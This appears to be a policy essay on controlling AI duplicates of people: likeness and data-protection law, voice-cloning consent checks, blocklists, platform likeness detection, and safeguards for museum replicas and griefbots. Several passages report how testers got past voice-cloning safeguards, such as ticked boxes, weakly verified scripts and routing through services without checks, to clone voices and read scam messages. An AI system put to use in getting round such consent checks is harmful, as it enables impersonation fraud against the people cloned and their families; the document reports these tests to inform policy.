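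California restricts the kind of contract that voice actors complain about. A clause that lets a digital replica do work the performer would have done in person is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. A vague clause can therefore still be enforceable if a lawyer or union negotiated it. The rule also wouldn't help an actor who signed a clause that clearly covered every use.

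#### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES Act, in its fourth version in about three years, would create a nationwide, licensable property right for every individual (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). People and companies that produce or distribute an unauthorised replica would be liable (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*), and platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*). The bill would also override future state laws on digital replicas (Piracy Monitor).

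Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* mentions penalties of up to $750,000 and a 10-year limit on licences. The limit would improve on licences granted "in perpetuity". But the voice assistant had come out only five or six years before its actor spoke to the researchers, so a 10-year licence would probably still have been in force.

Critics disagree about whether a person's likeness should be property. If it is, the people with the least bargaining power may sell theirs cheaply. Public Knowledge would rather update existing laws than create a new intellectual property right. The American Civil Liberties Union and the technology trade group NetChoice object on free speech grounds, and NetChoice argues that platforms would remove lawful content to avoid penalties.

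The bill is not yet law. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September.

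#### Denmark and its neighbours

Denmark had planned to have its rules in force by July 2026, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on 8 October. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hopes it will take effect at the new year. The bill would forbid sharing realistic imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, and one of its main aims is to make platforms remove them quickly.

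Satire would stay legal, and according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), so would parody and political or social criticism, unless they are misinformation that seriously endangers others. Stampe, who found a manipulated video of herself made from her profile picture, told B.T. that it will be hard to decide what is legal and that the courts will have to do so.

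The earlier draft put these protections in the Copyright Act, which gives platforms a familiar reason to remove a clip. But copyright is an odd fit because it rewards people for creating works, and people don't create their own faces. Cyprus took the same approach in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

A label can weaken a person's claim under some of these rules. Under the 2025 Danish draft, performers' protection against imitations depends on a risk of confusion, which clearly marking the imitation as artificial lowers, according to Mondaq. France's criminal law applies to synthetic images or speech shared without consent when the artificial origin is neither obvious nor stated, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Someone who shared a labelled duplicate of a French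 singer after she refused permission might therefore not commit that offence, though she could still rely on other laws.

#### Data protection

The EU's data protection law covers a living person's letters, messages and recordings as well as her face and voice. A company that relies on her consent must let her withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful. Companies can also rely on other grounds, such as a contract or a "legitimate interest", and different rules then apply if she objects.

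The data protection law also protects Tom, whose drinking the painter mentioned in a letter, because that is information about him. The likeness laws don't protect him, since the duplicate never imitates him. But the data protection law exempts purely personal activities, so it may not apply to a son who builds a griefbot on his own laptop and shows it to nobody.

Much of the newer legislation does not cover text-only duplicates. NO FAKES covers voices and visual likenesses, and Denmark's bill covers appearance, voice and performances. Neither would give the painter a clear claim against a text chatbot that answered in her name, with her opinions and turns of phrase. Right-of-publicity laws might help if the chatbot used her name to sell something. In the EU, she could use data protection law while she was alive, but her children would not inherit that protection.

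## Control over who creates and deploys duplicates

Most of these rights help only after someone has made a duplicate. In New Hampshire, someone used ElevenLabs' software to fake President Biden's voice in phone calls. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible, Fortune (2024) reported, but the calls had already gone out.

Several parties can act before a court does. A provider can refuse to clone a voice, and a museum can decide not to launch a duplicate. A platform can take down what its users publish, and whoever runs a duplicate can supervise it or switch it off. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, argues that these efforts have to work together. It also points out that Britain's Online Safety Act mostly covers services that users see, so Ofcom can only urge the companies that build or host the models to test them and delay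 risky releases.

### What a provider can check

The weakest check is a box that users tick to confirm they have the right to clone a voice. Fraudsters will tick it anyway, though it may make honest users stop and think.

A recorded consent statement is a stronger safeguard. On Microsoft's personal voice service, the speaker gives her name and states that a named company will use recordings of her voice to make a synthetic version. Microsoft uses the statement to verify that she is also the speaker in the audio submitted for cloning. An impostor who has only an old interview with her would not have this statement.

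A live check adds evidence that the speaker is present. The software shows her a text she could not have prepared for, she reads it aloud, and the software checks the words and the voice. A similar check can use a camera to check her face. These checks can show that she took part, but not that her permission was informed or freely given.

Some companies use strong and weak checks side by side. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish voice-cloning system in which professional clones require a live reading and a voice match, but instant clones require only the user's statement that the speaker agreed. The developers acknowledge this gap, and an impostor would presumably choose the instant version.

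Live checks, which require the speaker to read a text aloud, can also shut out people with a good reason to clone a voice. A man who has lost his speech can't pass one, so old recordings may be the only way to restore his voice. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* requires companies that offer personal voices to prevent their users from creating them from existing recordings. That stops an impostor from using a recorded interview, but it would also exclude this man. If every provider insisted on a live check, nobody could give a griefbot the voice of a person who had already died. Providers could have staff review these cases individually, which would be slower and more expensive.

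A voice-cloning company can keep a list of barred voices without the cooperation of the people the list protects. Its software compares each uploaded voice with those on the list and refuses any match. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, ElevenLabs blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures this way.

A provider can't simply add everyone, because every name is another chance of a false match. If the software wrongly matches two different speakers with probability f, and the list has N voices, the chance of refusing an honest user is roughly

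1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Suppose f, the chance that the software wrongly matches a user's voice to any one name on the list, is 1 in 10,000. With 500 names on the list, the software would refuse about 5% of honest users. With 50,000 names, it would refuse more than 99% of them. A consent check avoids this problem because it compares the voice with only one other recording. Lists therefore suit small groups of famous people, such as presidents and film stars, and would not have helped the school principal whose athletic director cloned his voice.

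Blocking voice clones of public figures also requires someone to choose which names to block. *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (OPB, 2024) describes a test that year in which ElevenLabs blocked researchers' attempts to clone the voices of American and British politicians. But it produced the voices of Ursula von der Leyen, Thierry Breton and Emmanuel Macron, even though 2024 was a European election year.

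### Tests of voice-cloning services

In the best-known test, from March 2025, Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. Their report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), delivered to a Senate subcommittee, says the researchers easily succeeded with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked only for a ticked box or a similar declaration.

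The other two companies, Resemble AI and Descript, asked the speaker to record something. The researchers easily got round Resemble AI's check, according to NBC Miami, while Descript's specific consent statement was "somewhat effective". Descript had the best check on the voice, but it was also one of four companies that let people open an account with just a name, an email address or both, so it knew very little about who its customers were.

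Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study was small and relied partly on the companies' own reports, and that some companies did not reply. The study also measured whether researchers could get past a check, rather than how many fraudsters it deters.

Some providers now describe stricter controls. ElevenLabs says in *Safety* that it vets users at sign-up, blocks celebrity and other high-risk voices, and requires verification for professional clones, but it accepts that no safety system is perfect. HeyGen, which makes talking-video avatars, requires verified consent and removes a person's voice on request, according to *HeyGen Voice* (2026). These accounts come from the companies themselves and are not test results.

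A newer test suggests that adding a check doesn't always help. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, working with law students at UCLA, tested Speechify with the voices of one private person and one public figure. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that neither had any real protection. Speechify had started asking users to read out a script, but the testers could easily get around this check. They used cloned voices to read known scam messages, including a grandchild's plea for bail money, and used a clone of Biden's voice to repeat the New Hampshire message.

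The complaint is an advocacy document about a single company, written to get regulators to act, but one of its arguments applies more widely. A script that the software doesn't properly verify may be worse than a bare tick-box, because people will assume the script protects them.

Consumer Reports also recommends that providers collect payment card details so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to a customer, which would help mainly after the harm is done. It further recommends that providers block phrases common in scams. This could prevent harm, but it might also stop an actor from recording a crime novel.

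### Chatbots that nobody approved

None of these checks applies to a text chatbot, which may need only a name and a short description to create. In October 2024 Drew Crecente discovered that someone had made a Character.AI chatbot with the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006. The company removed the chatbot after the family complained. Its rules already forbade impersonation, but it had not enforced them before the chatbot went online, so removal depended on Jennifer's family finding it.

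In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's services had hosted flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other stars without their permission. Users made many of them, but a Meta employee made at least three, including two of Swift. Meta deleted about a dozen shortly before the report appeared. Meta supplied the tool, hosted the chatbots and set the rules, so no other company could have refused to create or host them.

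The sexual role-play on Meta's Muse could stay private, so the people imitated had no page to report, and only the provider could have prevented it. A filter that blocks a list of names would miss anyone the user describes without naming, and it could wrongly block people who share a name with somebody famous. It would also block harmless uses, such as a student rehearsing an interview with a politician. A narrower rule against sexual role-play as any real person would prevent much of the harm in the Muse case.

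### Before a deployer launches one

Providers can use contracts to control what deployers do. Microsoft's code makes companies that offer personal voices collect consent, require user accounts and let people withdraw their voices. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) requires government bodies to get written approval before using its services.

The person being duplicated is usually not a party to these contracts, so she may be unable to enforce them. She can report a breach, and ElevenLabs has a form for reporting unauthorised use of a voice. The company can then suspend the account, but that means acting against a paying customer.

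Institutional review lets a committee refuse to create or deploy a duplicate. A museum's committee could read the permission, look at test results and ask about uses that the contract doesn't mention. Kozlovski and Makhortykh imagine a museum advertising itself with a duplicate of Eva Kor that says, "Come hear me speak at the museum this Thursday". They worry that this would turn her into a marionette, even if she had consented to appear in publicity. A committee that included people who knew her would probably object to an advertisement that a marketing department might consider acceptable.

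Kozlovski and Makhortykh point out that a curator may be blamed for a duplicate's answers without fully controlling them, and may get little credit when the duplicate works well. A committee could therefore be biased towards caution and reject duplicates that would do more good than harm. No study seems to have compared duplicates that went through committee review with ones that did not.

#### A monopoly over memory

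Kozlovski and Makhortykh want Holocaust museums and educators to take the lead because they are better equipped to recognise the ethical problems. A government could go further and reserve duplicates of genocide survivors, or other sensitive figures, for accredited museums and archives. Under such a rule, an app that offered 20,000 historical figures, including Himmler, could not have included anyone on the reserved list.

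However, accreditation would give a few institutions, and whoever funds them or appoints their directors, a monopoly over how duplicates portray the dead. A state museum could present a gentler version of a dissident whom the state had imprisoned. A daughter who objected could not legally build a rival duplicate from her mother's letters. Survivors with unusual views, such as Kor, would depend on staff who might find those views awkward.

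Technology companies might also keep much of the control. Kozlovski and Makhortykh note that the interactive recording of the survivor Inge Auerbacher came from StoryFile and Meta, not from a heritage institution. A museum with an exclusive licence would probably still rent its software from such a company, which could change the model or raise the price.

A better rule would let anyone with permission make a sensitive duplicate if they published a list of its sources, employed someone qualified to correct it and let outside historians question it. A museum would find it easier to meet these conditions than an app developer would, but the dissident's daughter could also meet them, perhaps with help from a university. Archives should also have to give her the same access to the letters that they give a museum.

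### After publication

Platforms can search for duplicates with likeness matching. YouTube began developing its system with the talent agency Creative Artists Agency in 2024, and in March 2026 extended it to a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that participants submit a government ID and a video selfie. The software searches uploads for their faces, and they can review the matches and request removal.

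YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says that a match does not guarantee removal, because the company protects parody and satire. Its reviewers also consider whether a video is realistic and has an AI label, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*. A label may therefore help an unauthorised duplicate stay online, as it can under some likeness laws.

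In September, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reported that YouTube had added voice matching to make its likeness detection system more accurate. By November the system could also block matching videos, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026). An uploader can dispute a block on one of four grounds, and a blocked video does not count as a strike against the channel, according to *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026). TikTok began testing its own tool in July, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026).

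Matching protects only people who enrol. YouTube discards the data on any face that doesn't match an enrolled person, which is good for privacy but means the tool doesn't help a school principal who has never heard of it. Enrolment requires a video selfie, so the children of a dead painter would need another way to enrol her. The software may also flag genuine footage, which YouTube's privacy rules don't allow the person to remove.

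#### How often and how fast

YouTube's Amjad Hanif said the number of removal requests was "really, really low" because most matches turn out to be harmless, according to techyes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. That may be right, but people may also make few requests because they expect a refusal or don't have time to review hundreds of matches. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know the numbers of matches, requests and removals, and how long each removal took.

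Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Other unauthorised duplicates have no such federal deadline. The NO FAKES bill, which YouTube supports, would require platforms to remove them quickly, according to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025).

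Even removal within 48 hours can be too slow. Suppose a clip gets half its eventual views on the first day and half of the remainder on the second. If the victim complains immediately and the platform takes the full 48 hours, removal prevents only a quarter of the views. Blocking the clip at upload would prevent all of them, but a wrong match would then block someone's legitimate video before anyone had seen it.

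Automated claims already cause wrongful removals. In October 2026, a company that mass-produces AI-generated videos for YouTube claimed ownership of musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a Bulgarian folk song. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube removed her video, which had 125,000 views, and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped its claim within minutes of an email from a journalist.

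Shokin's case involved copyright. A likeness claim requires proof of identity, so a stranger would find it harder to abuse, but the real person still could. For example, a senator might report a genuine recording of herself as a deepfake, and a reviewer with no record of its origin could believe her. Public Knowledge supports removal systems for intimate images but warns that people can abuse takedown systems by making false claims.

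Platforms could also withhold advertising income from a video while they investigate a complaint, without taking the video down. Slížek's *Falešný Jiří Grygar kázal na YouTube o Bohu a mimozemšťanech* describes fake YouTube videos in which the Czech astronomer Jiří Grygar preaches about God and aliens. People make videos like these to earn advertising income, so withholding it would remove their motive. It would also do less damage than a takedown if the complaint proved false.

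### While the duplicate is running

Kozlovski and Makhortykh propose most of the following controls for duplicates of Holocaust survivors. None of them seems to have had a controlled test on a duplicate:

| Control | What it might prevent | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing users beforehand | Belief in invented answers | Experiments on warnings about deepfakes, which reduced belief only partly |
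| Trained guides, during or after the conversation | Errors that nobody corrects | None found |
| Regular audits of answers | Errors that recur | Renze's audit of an AI-written memoir, which found many inventions |
| Limits on the length or number of sessions | Unhealthy attachment | None found |
| No memory of past chats | Unhealthy attachment | None found |
| Planned retirement of a griefbot | Endless dependence, or a sudden loss | Reactions to changes in the companion app Replika |

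A guide is probably the most useful of these in a museum, because she can correct the duplicate's answers before the visitors leave. But she has to hear the answers, which is practical for a school group but not for thousands of people using the duplicate at home.

An audit can cover those conversations, but rare errors need large samples. If a share p of answers are seriously wrong, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains at least one of them is

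1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the answers from a survivor's duplicate are seriously wrong, a random sample of 100 answers has a 63% chance of including a wrong one, and the museum needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance. If the rate is 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. The auditors also have to recognise the error. A museum should therefore add questions known to cause trouble, such as those about guilt and forgiveness, to its random sample.

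Session limits and a lack of memory suit a museum, where visitors are unlikely to become attached anyway. Kozlovski and Makhortykh also suggest that a duplicate could avoid asking questions, since people are less likely to bond with something that only answers. These measures are much harder to apply to a griefbot. If a griefbot of a woman's father forgets every conversation, she has to explain her divorce again each time she wants to talk about it. A thirty-minute limit might help her on most evenings but cut her off when she is most upset.

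#### Retiring a griefbot

In February 2023 Replika added filters that stopped its AI companions from having erotic conversations. Kozlovski and Makhortykh quote a user who compared the change to "losing a best friend". Such posts suggest that suddenly switching off a griefbot could feel like a second bereavement, although they don't show how common the reaction was, and Replika's companions are mostly invented characters.

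In 2024 the Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska proposed that companies develop dignified ways to retire griefbots, possibly including a digital funeral. In one of their scenarios, a dying parent secretly pays for a twenty-year griefbot subscription, and an adult child who finds the messages exhausting can't stop them. Retiring the griefbot would relieve that child, but a sibling who talked to it every day might dread losing it.

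The company could resolve this by letting each relative stop the messages separately. If it planned to close the service, it could give months of notice, return the letters and recordings, and let the mourner choose the date of the last conversation. These steps seem humane and fairly cheap, but nobody knows whether they would make the ending easier. To find out, a study would have to follow mourners for some time afterwards.

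### Does control bind only the law-abiding?

A fraudster can run a downloaded voice model on their own computer, where no provider asks for consent or adds a watermark. Critics conclude that checks by providers burden honest customers without affecting criminals. Public Knowledge calls restrictions on AI systems "a losing battle" and wants rules aimed at the people who deploy and misuse them.

That argument is strongest for general-purpose models, whose developers can't foresee every use. It is weaker for a company that clones voices on its own servers, because the company handles every request and can refuse it.

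The main reply, from Brookman, is that fraudsters rarely build their own tools. In the vast majority of cases in his testimony, they used commercial products, many of them free or very cheap. But he selected those cases, and a journalist can trace a recording more easily when a company has an account record. Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites $3.5 billion in reported American losses to impersonation scams in 2025, but that total covers impersonation of every kind and doesn't show how much involved cloned voices or which tools made them.

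The benefit of stricter checks depends on three unknown quantities. Let s be the share of harmful duplicates that people make with services that could check them, b the share of those attempts that better checks would block, and d the share of blocked users who succeed with another tool. The checks then prevent

s × b × (1 − d)

of all harmful duplicates. If s is 80% and b and d are both 50%, they prevent 20%. If d is 90%, they prevent only 4%.

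The 2024 test of politicians' voices suggests that d can be high. Three of the tools required a specific spoken statement, and the researchers got past this check with help from services that had no such requirement. One careless company can therefore weaken other companies' checks, which is a good reason for a common legal standard. Downloadable models would still be available under such a standard, but they take more skill and effort to use than a website.

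People probably differ in how much effort they will put into making a duplicate. An organised gang can hire someone to run its own model, while a student who wants to humiliate a teacher may give up after a provider's first refusal. If so, provider checks will prevent more casual cruelty than professional fraud. Platforms can catch some of the remaining duplicates when people post them to reach an audience, whatever tool they used, but can't detect duplicates used in phone calls.

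In phone fraud, the last person able to intervene may have no connection to AI. Brookman quotes a person in New York who went to the bank for $5,000 after a call from a supposed grandson. The teller recognised the scam and said so, but the customer did not believe her because they were sure the voice was the grandson's.
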